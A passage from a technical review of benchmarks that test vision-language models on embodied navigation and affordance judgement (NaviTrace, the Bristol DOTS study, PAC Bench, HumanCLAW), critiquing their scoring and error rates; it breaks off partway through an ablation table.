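Several of the systems above steer by points that a model marks in a camera image. *NaviTrace* (Windecker, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from ETH Zurich and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tests how well general models can do this for different bodies. For each question, the model receives one real photograph, an instruction and a body type, and must draw the path that body should take. The teams behind CAT and CrossTracer later used the benchmark to score their own systems.

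### The photographs and the four bodies

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios and more than 3,000 hand-drawn reference paths. Each scenario has one path for each body that suits it, and more where two ways were equally good. Most of the photographs come from phones and action cameras. An instruction either names a goal ("Go to the red car") or gives directions ("Go forward, then turn left at the traffic light").

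The model returns a path as a list of points. The path starts near the bottom centre of the image, where the traveller stands, and ends at the goal or where the way disappears from view. If a red light or a passing car makes it unsafe to go on, the path should end at a sensible place to wait.

The prompt describes each body in a sentence or two, without giving widths, weights or step heights. The person can use stairs and ramps but cannot climb tall obstacles. The legged robot is a quadruped like ANYmal that behaves much like a person but is shorter. The wheeled robot is a delivery robot that behaves like a wheelchair and cannot use stairs or escalators. The cyclist follows traffic rules, prefers bike lanes or streets, and also avoids stairs.

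The researchers tagged each scenario with one or more of seven categories:

| Category | Examples of what the path depends on |
|---|---|
| Geometric terrain | Stairs, cliffs, closed doors |
| Semantic terrain | Sidewalk or road, stiffness, friction |
| Accessibility | Wheelchair ramps, automatic doors |
| Visibility | Blocked views, poor light, unclear signs |
| Social norms | Crosswalks, signs to keep off the grass |
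| Moving obstacles | People, vehicles |
| Fixed obstacles | Debris, road closures |

### How the score works

A drawn path can stray from the right route, end in the wrong place, or cross ground that does not suit the body. Windecker and colleagues add up an error for each:

error = path distance + endpoint distance + ground penalty.

*Dynamic time warping* measures the path distance. It pairs every point on the drawn path with at least one point on the reference path, keeps the pairs in order, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance in pixels. It can therefore compare paths with different numbers of points. The endpoint distance is the distance between the two paths' last points.

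For the ground penalty, a vision model labels every pixel as road, sidewalk, snow and so on, and the researchers set a penalty value by hand for each label and body. The ground penalty is the average of these values along the drawn path, excluding a tolerance band around the reference path. Snow has a value of 150 for the person and the legged robot, and 800 for the wheeled robot and the bicycle. Road has a value of 0 for the bicycle and 400 for the other three.

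The researchers then rescale the error. A vertical line up the middle of the image has an error of 3,234.75 and scores 0, while a perfect path scores 100:

score = 100 × (3,234.75 − error) / 3,234.75.

A score of 34.38 therefore corresponds to an error of about 2,123, and a score of 75.40 to about 796. A path worse than the vertical line gets a negative score. A path that wrongly runs over snow for its whole length loses about 25 points for the wheeled robot but only 5 for the legged one.

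The cost table has no entry for stairs, although the ability to use them is the most obvious difference between the two robots. Suppose a ramp and a staircase run side by side between the same two places. The wheeled robot's reference path has ten points, six of them on the ramp. The model draws the same path, but with those six points shifted 100 pixels sideways onto the stairs. The path distance is 600 and the endpoint distance is 0. If the vision model labels the steps as sidewalk, the penalty is also 0, and the path scores 81, even though a real wheeled robot following it would get stuck at the bottom step or fall.

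The researchers checked the score against human opinion by having people compare drawn paths in pairs and turning their choices into a ranking. Path distance alone had a rank correlation of 0.842 with this ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. Adding the endpoint raised it to 0.866, and adding the ground penalty, which completes the score, raised it to 0.871. Windecker and colleagues call the last step a clear gain, but it is very small. The paths included deliberately bad ones, which almost any measure would rank low, so the correlation is good evidence that the score separates good paths from bad ones but weaker evidence that it can choose between two good models.

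### Finding the goal and drawing the way to it

Of the eight models in the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 34.38. GPT-5, Qwen 3 VL and o3 followed, and the vertical line scored slightly below o3. Some models scored below zero. Human experts, who divided the test scenarios among themselves, scored 75.40.

To find out where Gemini lost points, the researchers separated choosing the goal from drawing the path to it. In one version, Gemini marked only the goal, and a program joined it to the start with a straight line. In another, Gemini received the true start and goal and drew the path between them. The researchers also scored a straight line from the true start to the true goal, which needs no model.

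| | Straight line | Path drawn by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini chooses the goal | 29.65 | 34.38 |
| True goal supplied | 51.89 | 56.55 |

Supplying the correct goal adds about 22 points in either column. Letting Gemini draw the path instead of using a straight line adds less than 5 in either row. A straight line to the correct goal beats Gemini's own goal and path by more than 17 points. The goal made a larger difference than anything else the researchers varied, and they call finding it the dominant failure.

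That conclusion holds for Gemini's own score but is less certain as an explanation of the 41-point gap between Gemini and the human experts. Giving Gemini the goal closes 22 of those points and leaves 19. But the experts had to find the goal themselves, so path drawing may account for more than those 19 points. If the experts would have scored just two points higher with the goal supplied, path drawing would account for slightly more of the gap than goal finding.

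The score also penalises a wrong goal heavily, because a misplaced endpoint adds to both the endpoint distance and the path distance, and the points leading to it add to the path distance too. The right endpoint can depend on the body. If a ramp disappears round a corner, the wheeled robot's path ends at that corner, while the legged robot's path might end at the top of the stairs. In such cases, supplying the endpoint also reveals which route suits the body, so some of the 22 points may come from Gemini no longer having to make that affordance judgement.

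### Scores published since

Windecker and colleagues keep the reference paths for half the scenarios secret. Developers can submit their models' paths to a public leaderboard to be scored against these secret paths. The organisers of a robotics workshop offered a prize for the best entry submitted between 13 May and 3 July 2026, according to OWN Workshop's *NaviTrace Leaderboard*.

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published scores for seven systems, including their own CrossTracer:

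| System | Overall | Legged robot | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossTracer | 45.7 | 46.4 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7 | 36.5 | 31.1 |
| RoboBrain 2.5 (8B) | 28.0 | 29.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.2 | 28.4 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| MiMo-Embodied (8B) | −33.6 | −51.8 | −47.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −41.3 | −45.3 | −34.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about one point more here than in the original test, so differences that small between models mean little. Training for robotics does not guarantee a good score. RoboBrain and MiMo-Embodied are both small models built for embodied tasks, but their scores are more than 60 points apart.

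The general models in the table all date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so current models may be closer to human experts. The goal again proved important. CrossTracer's score rose from 45.7 to 63.9 when Wang and colleagues gave it the goal's position in the image as well as the instruction.

### Similar scores for different bodies

In the original test, each model scored similarly across the four bodies. Windecker and colleagues call this key finding "embodiment robustness" and take it as a sign that models have general trouble locating things in images rather than trouble with particular bodies. They also warn that similar scores don't establish equal competence across bodies, because the models' overall weakness may hide differences.

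CrossTracer's results justify the warning. Its first network, used alone and given no information about the body, scored 23.9 for the bicycle, 22.6 for the person, 22.5 for the legged robot and 21.4 for the wheeled robot. The scores are probably close because one route, such as a clear sidewalk straight to the goal, often suits several bodies. Similar scores across bodies therefore don't show whether a system accounts for each body or ignores them all.

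Uneven scores across bodies would not answer the question either. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.3 for the person and 31.1 for the wheeled robot. The model may be worse at judging where a wheeled robot can go, or the wheeled robot's routes may be harder to draw.

In the accessibility category, where ramps and barriers matter most, CrossTracer's first network scored −3.2. Adding the second network, which receives the robot type, raised this to 33.8, a gain of 37 points compared with 23 overall. This suggests that information about the body helps in scenarios that depend on it, although scenarios about social norms gained almost as much, and those about geometric terrain, which include stairs, gained only about the average.

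A more direct test would keep the photograph and the instruction fixed, change only the body, and check whether the path moves from the stairs to the ramp. NaviTrace makes this possible because many of its photographs have reference paths for several bodies. The CAT team's stricter measure came close to this test, and CAT did little better than guessing on it.

### A correct explanation with a wrong path

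Some of the models reason in words before they answer. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 was instructed to go to a red car. In its written reasoning, it distinguished the possible routes and identified the correct one, but the path it then drew did not match. Windecker and colleagues report that this was a common pattern with o3, though they give no count. They attribute it to a gap between reasoning in language and spatial grounding, especially in finding passable ground in the image.

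A supervisor who read only the explanation would have approved the plan, but a robot following the points would have gone the wrong way. A sound explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence that its path is sound. CapNav found that models' explanations hardly ever contradict the body profile, but this is also weak evidence that the models can mark a sound path, because CapNav's routes are lists of place names and no model had to locate them in an image.

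It is better to check the path itself. A program could plot the points on the photograph, label the ground beneath them, and compare those labels with the explanation. If the explanation recommends the ramp but half the points lie on the steps, the program can reject the plan before the robot moves. This check depends on correct labels, and some vision models have no label for stairs, as the scoring table shows.

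The red car case does not show which step failed. The model may have mislocated the route it chose, or located it correctly but drawn the path badly. To find out which, an experimenter could ask the model to mark one point on the chosen route before drawing the rest. If that point is wrong, the model has failed to locate the route.

### Leaving the drawing to a trained model

*WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the NaviTrace researchers, uses a specially trained model rather than a general one to draw the path. A general VLM first reads directions from a web map, a satellite picture and recent camera images, and issues one short command, such as "Turn left at the intersection". The second model, which the team trained on 1.19 million examples, then draws the path for that command.

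The drawing model marks the goal before it draws anything else. Patel and colleagues found that a model that draws the path directly tends not to settle on one branch at a junction, whereas choosing the goal first commits it to one. The model also receives five earlier camera images, so it can recognise when it has already completed a turn.

On 953 hand-drawn paths, the drawing model scored 83.2 by NaviTrace's measure and chose the correct side in 97.9 per cent of turns. Three other navigation models that follow instructions in words chose the wrong side in 23 to 34 per cent of turns. The score of 83.2 cannot be compared with the human experts' 75.40, because the photographs and commands were different and some of the training data came from NaviTrace. The result is still good evidence that a model can learn to find the goal from enough suitable examples.

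In the same experiment, Patel and colleagues gave VAMOS and another planner, CityWalker, the goal points that their own model had chosen, since neither planner can follow commands in words. Both scored only about 57, so the shape of the path made a difference of about 26 points even when the goal was the same.

The drawing model's input doesn't describe the robot. The model's paths can pass close to a pole or run through a parked bicycle, and a separate controller trained for the robot has to steer round these obstacles. A model can therefore score highly on NaviTrace's measure without any information about the body that will follow the path. Patel and colleagues suggest a path predictor that accounts for the body as possible future work.

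### What a line on a photograph leaves out

A drawn line has no width, so a path 10 cm from a wall gets no penalty for being too close, even if the robot is 70 cm wide. Windecker and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot account for exact robot dimensions. NaviTrace tests broad differences between kinds of body, such as whether a robot can use stairs, not whether a particular robot fits through a gap.

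The same error in pixels also covers more ground when the target is farther away. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sits 1.5 m above a flat floor. A point on the floor *d* metres away then appears 1,500/*d* pixels below the horizon. If the model marks a point 25 pixels too high, the mark lands 16 cm too far away for a target at 3 m, and 30 m too far away for a target at 30 m. Both mistakes add the same 25 pixels to the endpoint distance. A large error far away may do little harm, because a moving robot can draw a new path as it gets closer, as WayTrace does every few seconds. The robot has less time to correct a small error near its feet.

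Each scenario is a still image, so the model cannot see around corners, track a pedestrian's movement or learn from a robot's stumble. Most of the photographs were taken in Switzerland, in daylight and in clear or cloudy weather, so the scores may not hold at night, in rain, or in cities with different kerbs, signs and traffic rules.

The most serious omission for safety is an option to refuse. The prompt states that every task has a solution, and the model has to return a path. A model may end its path at a red light, but it has no way to answer that the wheeled robot cannot reach the goal.

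The choice of reference paths removes the same cases from the data. In the half of the benchmark with public reference paths, 501 scenarios have a path for the legged robot but only 276 have one for the wheeled robot, according to Voxel51's *Dataset Card for NaviTrace*. Since the researchers drew paths only for suitable bodies, many of the scenarios without a wheeled-robot path are presumably ones where that robot should not go. A model that always sent the wheeled robot up the stairs when there was no ramp would lose no points, because NaviTrace has no reference path to score it against.

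## Do models err towards caution or towards danger?

NaviTrace gives models no way to refuse, so its scores can't show whether they approve too much or too little. Models can make either error in the University of Bristol study by Jones and colleagues, which reports that VLMs rarely approve an action that a robot cannot perform but often miss one that it can. If this held generally, a model's mistake about what a robot can do would usually waste the owner's time rather than destroy the robot.

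### Six small robots and a humanoid

The researchers imagined six versions of a small wheeled robot called DOTS, which can scoop, push, pick, lift, cut or collect. The pushing robot can push objects larger and heavier than itself, but only forwards. The lifting robot can raise objects vertically "as long as I can get underneath them". The cutting robot can cut only paper, plastic or wood. For comparison, they also included a humanoid with "the same capabilities as a human", which they scored only on pushing, picking and lifting.

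The dataset has 100 objects, including a pebble, a tissue and a metal rod, in 774 labelled instances. Real DOTS robots filmed 14 of the objects (246 instances) in a cluttered indoor arena. The other 86 objects (528 instances) appear in images and videos that the researchers generated, using Google's Veo 3 for the videos. People labelled what each robot could do with each object.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each processed the material five times. Given an image and a description of one robot, a model listed actions and the objects suited to each, such as "scoop: cup, tennis ball".

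### Matching words and counting errors

The models answered in their own words, so a program had to decide whether, for example, "grab" meant the same as the label "pick". It used a small language model that turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that phrases with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two phrases with vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

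similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

Anything above 0.45 counts as a match. The researchers picked this value after looking at a sample of typical answers. The program compares the actions first, and looks at the objects listed under an action only if the action matches a label. It then counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) and calculates

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

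which is the same measure that CapNav uses for feasibility, written in another form.

Suppose the humanoid is looking at a tennis ball. The labels are "push", "pick" and "lift", and the model outputs "throw", "squeeze" and "pick up". One label has a match and two do not, so F1 is 2 / (2 + 0 + 2) = 0.5. Yet all three outputs are correct, because a robot with human capabilities can throw, squeeze and pick up a tennis ball.

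### Scores that a reckless program would beat

The mean F1 for the humanoid was 0.53 with Claude, 0.51 with GPT-5 and 0.36 with Gemini. Gemini did best on the six other robots, with a mean of 0.50. All three models generally recognised what the humanoid could pick up but did badly on what it could push. They did better with the robot whose description mentions pushing. Scores were also higher for food, litter and sports equipment than for construction items. Jones and colleagues attribute this to training data full of people eating and playing sport. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

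These means look worse next to a program that finds every object and approves every action. If each of the 774 instances counts once for each robot, the labels give the following numbers:

| Robot | Instances it can act on | Instances it cannot | F1 for always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 735 | 39 | 0.97 |
| Pick | 533 | 241 | 0.82 |
| Collect | 507 | 267 | 0.79 |
| Scoop | 499 | 275 | 0.78 |
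| Cut | 253 | 521 | 0.49 |
| Lift | 11 | 763 | 0.03 |

The average of the last column is 0.65, compared with Gemini's 0.50. The reckless program would score 0.97 for the humanoid, which can do nearly everything on its list. The comparison is rough because the published means may weight objects and actions differently, but the gap for the humanoid is too large to come from weighting.

F1 rewards approval in this way because its formula leaves out true negatives, the correct refusals. This makes the score misleading for the lifting robot. Gemini never approved a lift, so it was right about the instances the robot cannot lift and wrong about the 11 it can. With no true positives, its F1 for lifting is 0, slightly below the 0.03 for a program that approves every lift.

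### Balls on the floor and a screwdriver

According to the abstract, the models gave few false positives for every robot and every kind of object, but the results section includes two exceptions. Claude and GPT-5 often wrongly listed objects on the ground as things the lifting robot could lift. All three models also tended to list objects as cuttable that the cutting robot could not cut, including a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot.

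These two robots account for 1,284 (61 per cent) of the 2,106 cases in which one of the six small robots could not act on an object. The pushing robot has only 39 such cases, and so only 39 chances for a wrong approval. The claim of few false positives therefore holds best where there were few chances for one, though the scooping, picking and collecting robots, with about 250 chances each, give it some support.

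The researchers take the lifting errors as a sign of poor spatial reasoning. The robot is half a metre tall, so it can't get underneath a ball on the floor. But the description doesn't specify where the lifting mechanism is, and a reader could imagine forklift prongs that slide under the ball. The models may have misread an ambiguous sentence. That would be a milder fault than poor spatial reasoning, but the robot would still try the lift, and an engineer's own body profile could easily contain a similarly ambiguous sentence.

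The cutting errors are harder to excuse because the description named the permitted materials. A model may have applied the rule only to a golf ball's plastic cover or a screwdriver's plastic handle, and not to the rubber or steel inside. Cutting is also the action where a wrong approval is most likely to hurt somebody, since a blade pressed against a hard, round ball can slip.

### Whether a missing answer is a refusal

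The models had to list the objects the scooping robot could scoop, rather than answer yes or no for each one, and the scoring treats anything missing from the list as a "no". A model could leave out a cup because it judged the cup too heavy, did not notice it, or called it something that scored below 0.45. Only the first reason reflects caution. Short lists also keep false positives down, since a model that overlooks an object the robot cannot lift gets credit for a correct "no".

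Jones and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They found that the humanoid's misces came largely from plausible actions that were not on the list, such as throwing, and they suggest that people check each answer instead of comparing it with a fixed list. For the six small robots, the models suggested far fewer unlisted actions, and the researchers conclude that the remaining misses reflect caution. The low number of unlisted actions rules out one explanation for those misses but not the other two. In a quick trial on the real footage, adding a simple task description to the prompt raised the small robots' average score by 0.03 to 0.1, so at least some of the misses depended on the prompt.

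The effect of wording can be much larger. *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which eight VLMs were each shown eight objects whose correct action was "push". When the prompt let the model choose which part of the object to discuss, only one of the 64 answers was correct. When the prompt named the part, seven of the eight models got at least seven objects right. A tester who saw only the first result might have concluded that the models were extremely cautious about pressing buttons.

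The better scores do not show good judgement of the picture either. Sattigeri tested three OpenAI models on 19 objects with parts such as doors, drawers and buttons. When the prompt named the part, GPT-5 chose the right action for 13 objects with the picture and 17 without it. In this set, the part's name was enough to determine the action, so a model could answer "pull" for a hinged door without looking at it. GPT-4o mini appeared to use the picture. When the prompt gave both the part's name and its position, it got 16 right with the picture and 9 without it.

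GPT-5 also chose "lift vertically", one of the answers on the list, in only two of 356 predictions, and it missed all nine cases in which a changed request called for that answer. Those misses look like caution about lifting, but they may come partly from the model's tendency to use that answer rarely.

A model's list also depends on the role the prompt gives it. In a working paper, Farzulla (2026) showed two VLMs the same scenes, with each prompt assigning one of seven personas. On average, two descriptions of the same scene under different personas shared fewer than 10 per cent of their words. Some of that difference is only vocabulary, but a measure of meaning also changed substantially. Many of those answers would count as misses if they were scored against a fixed set of three labels.

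### Generated video and imaginary tools

About two thirds of the Bristol instances come from generated material. Jones and colleagues found that mean scores on real and generated material differed by no more than 0.05, and they call any bias negligible. That is reassuring about the average, but the real footage covers only 14 objects in one arena. The comparison also doesn't show whether the labels are right. A brick in a generated video has no weight, so whoever labelled it had to judge from its appearance whether it was under 1 kg, just as the models did.

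No robot acted on any of the answers, and the tools are planned but not yet built. The study measures how well models agree with people about what such robots should be able to do. It can't show whether a wrong approval would have led to a jammed scoop, a slipped blade or no problem at all.

### Properties, affordances and constraints

A benchmark from Arizona State University reaches a much less reassuring result. Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *PAC Bench*, split the knowledge a robot needs before handling an object into three parts and tested each separately:

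- *Properties* are facts about the object, such as its weight, density or hardness. The model sees a photograph with a box round the object and picks from a short list of options.
- *Affordances* are what the object can be used for. The model has to list them, and people had written down up to three for each of 115 kinds of object. For a chair, these are sitting, climbing and putting things on it.
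- *Constraints* are conditions that block an action in a particular scene. The model reads a proposed action and has to work out what would prevent it.

The simulated constraint scenes cover four problems: an object that won't fit or balance, a block with another on top of it, an unstable stack, and an object out of reach. Each problem has ten layouts, each seen from three cameras, for 120 images in total. The real scenes show a table in front of a Unitree G1 humanoid. One question is whether the pen can go into the pen holder, which is upside down. The main text gives 2,727 real scenarios, but the appendix lists 53. The published scores fit 53, since they rise in steps of about 1.9 points, which is one answer in 53.

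The table gives average scores in per cent for five of the models. For affordances, a model needed to name only one of the listed uses.

| Model | Properties | Affordances | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 35.2 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.4 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41.8 | 40.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.6 | 22.3 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.9 | 24.4 | 5.6 |

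The best published averages were 49.4 per cent for properties, 40.9 for affordances and 25.8 for constraints. Constraints therefore had the lowest scores, although not for every model. Gemini's 25.8 mistakenly leaves out the real scenes, which would lower it to 23.3. The paper's table also gives Qwen 3 an average of 3.3 for constraints, but its fifteen individual scores average 24.9, which would put it first. Neither correction changes the order of the three parts.

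The three columns differ in difficulty, however. Random guessing would average about 36 per cent on properties. Seven of the 14 models with a published average scored below that, and the best scored only about 13 points above it. A few results probably reflect a technical fault. Qwen 3 scored exactly 0 on all six properties in the robot's own photographs, which would be very unlikely even with random guessing.

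The affordance scores have the same weakness as the Bristol labels. One person wrote the list for each kind of object, and in the robot's photographs the most common entry was "act as weight". A model that said a mug can hold coffee would get no credit if the list had only "act as weight". When Gundawar and colleagues required every listed use, almost all scores fell to about zero. They also tested the models without specifying a robot, so "affordance" here means what people generally do with an object.

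### Approving the impossible

The constraint questions are the most directly relevant to danger. In one set, the proposed action is to put a blue block into a brown box that cannot hold it. Each model must say whether anything prevents this, and its answer is correct if it calls the task impossible. Fourteen of the 17 models did not call it impossible for any of the 30 images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did for four.

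Low scores on the other simulated problems are harder to interpret because they mix wrong approvals with objections that did not match the expected one. For example, when a red block is at the bottom of a stack, a reply gets credit only if it warns that the block on top might fall. A model that sensibly advised moving the top block first could be marked wrong.

The answers also changed with the camera's position. In the ten layouts with one block on top of another, Gemini gave the expected warning for nine when it saw the stack from the front and for three when it saw the stack from the robot's own position. A robot usually can't choose the better view unless it already knows that one exists. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

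### How the mix of questions decides the verdict

The Bristol study finds models too cautious and PAC Bench finds them too permissive, although both studies tested versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the disagreement could come from the questions. In the Bristol data, the right answer for the humanoid is yes in 95 per cent of cases. In PAC Bench, the right answer to all 53 questions about real scenes is no, and answers about the simulated scenes earn credit only for naming an obstacle.

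Suppose a model ignores the picture and answers yes 60 per cent of the time. On the humanoid's 2,322 cases, it would wrongly reject about 883 actions and wrongly approve about 69, so it would look very cautious. On the 53 real scenes, the same behaviour would look dangerous, because the model would wrongly approve about 32 actions and could not wrongly reject any.

Error counts therefore can't show whether models lean towards caution or danger. A tester needs to know how often a model rejects safe actions and how often it approves unsafe ones, measured on the same kind of question, with many cases where the right answer is yes and many where it is no. CapNav includes both kinds of case. Its models reported obstacles that weren't there more often than they missed size limits, and fine-tuning added false alarms about narrow passages. Together, the studies don't show that models generally lean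 either way. The Bristol results show that one model can be too cautious about one action and too permissive about another, so an engineer would have to measure both rates for each action and each body.

### Two per cent, fifty times a day

Even a low false positive rate makes a wrong approval likely when a robot makes many judgements. Suppose a model wrongly approves 2 per cent of the places its robot cannot pass, and the robot meets 50 such places a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model gets all 50 right is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. The chance of at least one wrong approval is about 64 per cent each day and 99.9 per cent over a week.

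The errors may well not be independent. A robot that follows the same route every day meets the same 50 places, and a model may judge each of them the same way every time. In that case, a first day without mistakes makes a second one much more likely, and a mistake on the first day will probably recur every day after that. Either way, the average over many such routes is one wrong approval a day.

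Most wrong approvals may not cause accidents, because a later check or the robot's own balance could prevent them. If a robot receives one wrong approval a day and one in a hundred leads to a fall, it will fall about once every 100 days. A company with 1,000 such robots would have about ten falls a day.

To bring the daily chance of a wrong approval down to 1 per cent, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model meets that rate, researchers would have to test it on about 15,000 impassable places without one wrong approval. The Bristol study has at most 763 negative cases for any one robot.

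### Choosing a threshold

An engineer can trade one error for the other if the model gives a probability that the robot can pass, as the affordance function in VAMOS does. The robot goes ahead only if this probability, *p*, is above a threshold. Let *a* be the cost of a wrong approval and *r* the cost of a needless refusal. Going ahead has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and refusing has an expected cost of *p* × *r*. Going ahead is cheaper when

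*p* > *a* / (*a* + *r*).

If a wrong approval is as bad as a needless detour, the threshold for approving a job is 0.5. If it is 500 times as bad, the threshold is 500/501, or about 0.998. A safety filter that caught nine in ten wrong approvals would make them only 50 times as bad on average, and the threshold could drop to about 0.98. A good filter therefore prevents collisions and also lets the robot accept more jobs.

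A higher threshold also has a price. With invented error rates, a robot that meets 50 impassable and 200 passable places a day might do as follows:

| Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate | Chance of a wrong approval each day | Needless refusals each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 64% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 20% | 10% | 40 |
| 0.99 | 0.02% | 50% | 1% | 100 |

A delivery robot that refuses 100 passable places a day is close to useless, and its owner will be tempted to lower the threshold for proceeding. But changing the threshold can't reduce both needless refusals and unsafe attempts. That takes better information, such as a depth measurement of a gap. The robot could also stop at a doubtful place and measure it from closer, which might turn a needless refusal into a delay of a few seconds. On a staircase, it would have to do this before it starts climbing.

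The formula also works only if the scores are true probabilities, and those in VAMOS may not be. The VLMs in the Bristol study gave only lists, with no scores. An engineer could make a crude score by asking the same question five times and approving an action only if it appears on all five lists.

Asking again helps only with errors that vary from one run to the next. If a model takes "get underneath" to cover a ball on the floor, it will probably do so all five times, and the ball will pass even the strictest vote. To fix that error, the engineer would have to rewrite the description or add a program that checks whether the object is higher than the robot.

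## Does sound judgement survive once the model has to act?

In CapNav and the Bristol study, the test ends once the model answers a question. A robot acts on the answer and then needs another decision, perhaps hundreds of times on one errand. Engineers call this a *closed loop*, because each action changes what the model sees next. The model also has to keep track of where the robot's body is, which a question about a single picture doesn't test.

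Failures in a closed loop are hard to trace. A humanoid may fall on a staircase because of a bad plan or poor motor control. *HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project by Meta and four universities, separates these causes by giving VLMs a simulated human body that cannot lose its balance.

### A body that cannot fall over

HumanCLAW repeats the same cycle every half second of simulated time:

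1. The VLM receives the instruction, one colour picture from the body's own viewpoint, and a text record of its recent steps.
2. It lists what is in view and roughly how far away, states an aim for the next few seconds, and picks one bodily skill with a number attached, such as a turn of 30 degrees.
3. A checking prompt, the *verifier*, compares certain skills with the current picture and can replace them.
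4. A motion generator, which learned from recordings of human movement, turns the skill into half a second of whole-body motion.
5. The simulator carries out the motion and produces the next picture.

The eight skills are walking, stepping sideways, stepping back, turning, climbing stairs, descending stairs, sitting and stopping. The sitting skill lowers the body where it stands. To seat the body on a sofa, the model has to walk it to the sofa, turn its back to the sofa and then use the sitting skill.

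HumanCLAW moves the joints directly at the speeds the motion requires, whereas in an ordinary physics simulation motors push on the joints and the body may topple. Gravity still applies in HumanCLAW, walls block the body, and a chair slides when an arm hits it. The generator also follows commands closely, with walks covering 97 per cent of the requested distance on average and turns 99 per cent of the requested angle. On stairs it achieves only 74 to 79 per cent of the requested step height. So away from stairs, a failed episode most likely comes from the model's choice of skill.

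### Finding, reaching and sitting

The benchmark has 1,218 episodes in 41 simulated houses, and each episode allows 100 steps, or 50 seconds of movement. In 597 of them the model has to find a bed, couch or toilet, go to it and sit on it. The other 621 have a chair, potted plant or television as the target and end once the body reaches it. Each stage requires a physical result and a matching report or decision from the model:

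- *Find*: the target fills at least 100 pixels of a 512 by 512 picture, and the model reports seeing it.
- *Reach*: the body is within 20 cm of a box drawn round the target, and the model chooses to stop.
- *Sit*: the hips are touching the target when the model stops.

Li and colleagues tested nine models. Six of them are in the table, with all figures in per cent.

| Model | Finds | Reaches | Sits | Steps with a collision |
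|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.9 | 42.4 | 16.8 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.1 | 28.7 | 11.1 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 58.5 | 21.6 | 3.5 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 13.9 | 3.4 | 43.4 |
| Claude 4.8 | 32.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 44.2 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 46.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 51.2 |

The sitting figures are shares of the 597 episodes with something to sit on, so Gemini 3.1 sat down successfully about 100 times. The paper's statement that Gemini 3.1 completes the task in 16.8 per cent of all episodes is therefore imprecise.

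Across the nine models, the legs or feet hit something in 28 to 45 per cent of steps, the arms or hands in 20 to 35 per cent, and the head in under 7 per cent. It is hard to judge danger from these shares because they appear to include any contact except with the floor. The model's instructions are to approach the target to "zero distance", so leaning against the target sofa may count as a collision. A low share can also mean that the body hardly moved. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest overall share, 34.5 per cent, and never managed to sit.

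### Where the episodes went wrong

A program replayed each failed episode and used fixed rules to assign it one cause. In the first stage, the most common cause was an aimless search that never brought the target into view (38 per cent of failures). In another 23 per cent, the target appeared but the model didn't report it. Li and colleagues conclude that recognition is largely solved. This is fair for Gemini 3.1, which reported the target in about 93 per cent of the episodes where one appeared, but Claude 4.8 did so in only 59 per cent.

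The models found the target in 5,473 episodes and then failed to reach it in 3,706 of them.

| What happened after the model found the target | Share of the 3,706 failures |
|---|---|
| It stopped, but the body had never come within 20 cm | 30% |
| The body came within 20 cm, but the model didn't stop | 20% |
| It turned away and lost sight of the target | 16% |
| It kept commanding movement while the body was stuck | 14% |
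| The body moved freely but never closed in | 10% |
| It kept reporting a target that had left the picture | 9% |

Gemini 3.1 often stopped slightly too far from the target, while GPT-5.5 often reached it and carried on. Gemini brought the body within 20 cm of the target in 44.7 per cent of all episodes and stopped there in nearly all of those. GPT-5.5 came that close in 27.7 per cent but stopped in only half of them. Widening the limit to a metre raises Gemini's success rate by ten points, to 52.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5's by less than two.

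In 726 episodes, a model stopped beside something it was supposed to sit on. It then failed to sit in 513 of them:

| What happened beside the seat | Share of the 513 failures |
|---|---|
| The body sat down with nothing underneath | 58% |
| The model never tried to sit | 19% |
| The body sat on the wrong object or the floor | 14% |
| The body sat on the target and then moved off it | 9% |

The 58 per cent is a share of failures. Of the roughly 629 attempts to sit after a successful approach, about 298 (47 per cent) were made with nothing underneath the body. The simulated body just squats in mid-air, but a real humanoid that shifted its weight back onto a missing seat could fall over backwards.

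Some of the paper's labels imply more than its rules can detect. The paper labels an episode "unaware arrived" whenever the body came within 20 cm of the target and the model never stopped. A model that reached the back of a sofa, set off round it to get to the front and ran out of steps would also get this label, even though walking round was sensible.

### The verifier

Li and colleagues noticed that the models' distance estimates got worse as the record of past steps grew longer. A model might report reaching an object that was still far away. The verifier therefore uses a short question about the current picture and leaves out the long record. Before a walk, it checks whether the way ahead is clear. Before a stop, it checks whether the body has arrived. Before the turn that precedes sitting, it checks whether the body is flush against the seat and whether the turn would put the seat directly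 behind it. If the answer is no, another skill replaces the proposed one. Stepping back has no check because the picture doesn't show what is behind the body.

To measure what each part contributes, the researchers removed them one at a time in 100 episodes with Gemma 4 31B.

| Version | Finds | Reaches | Sits | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 58% | 27% | 18.9% | 78.5 |
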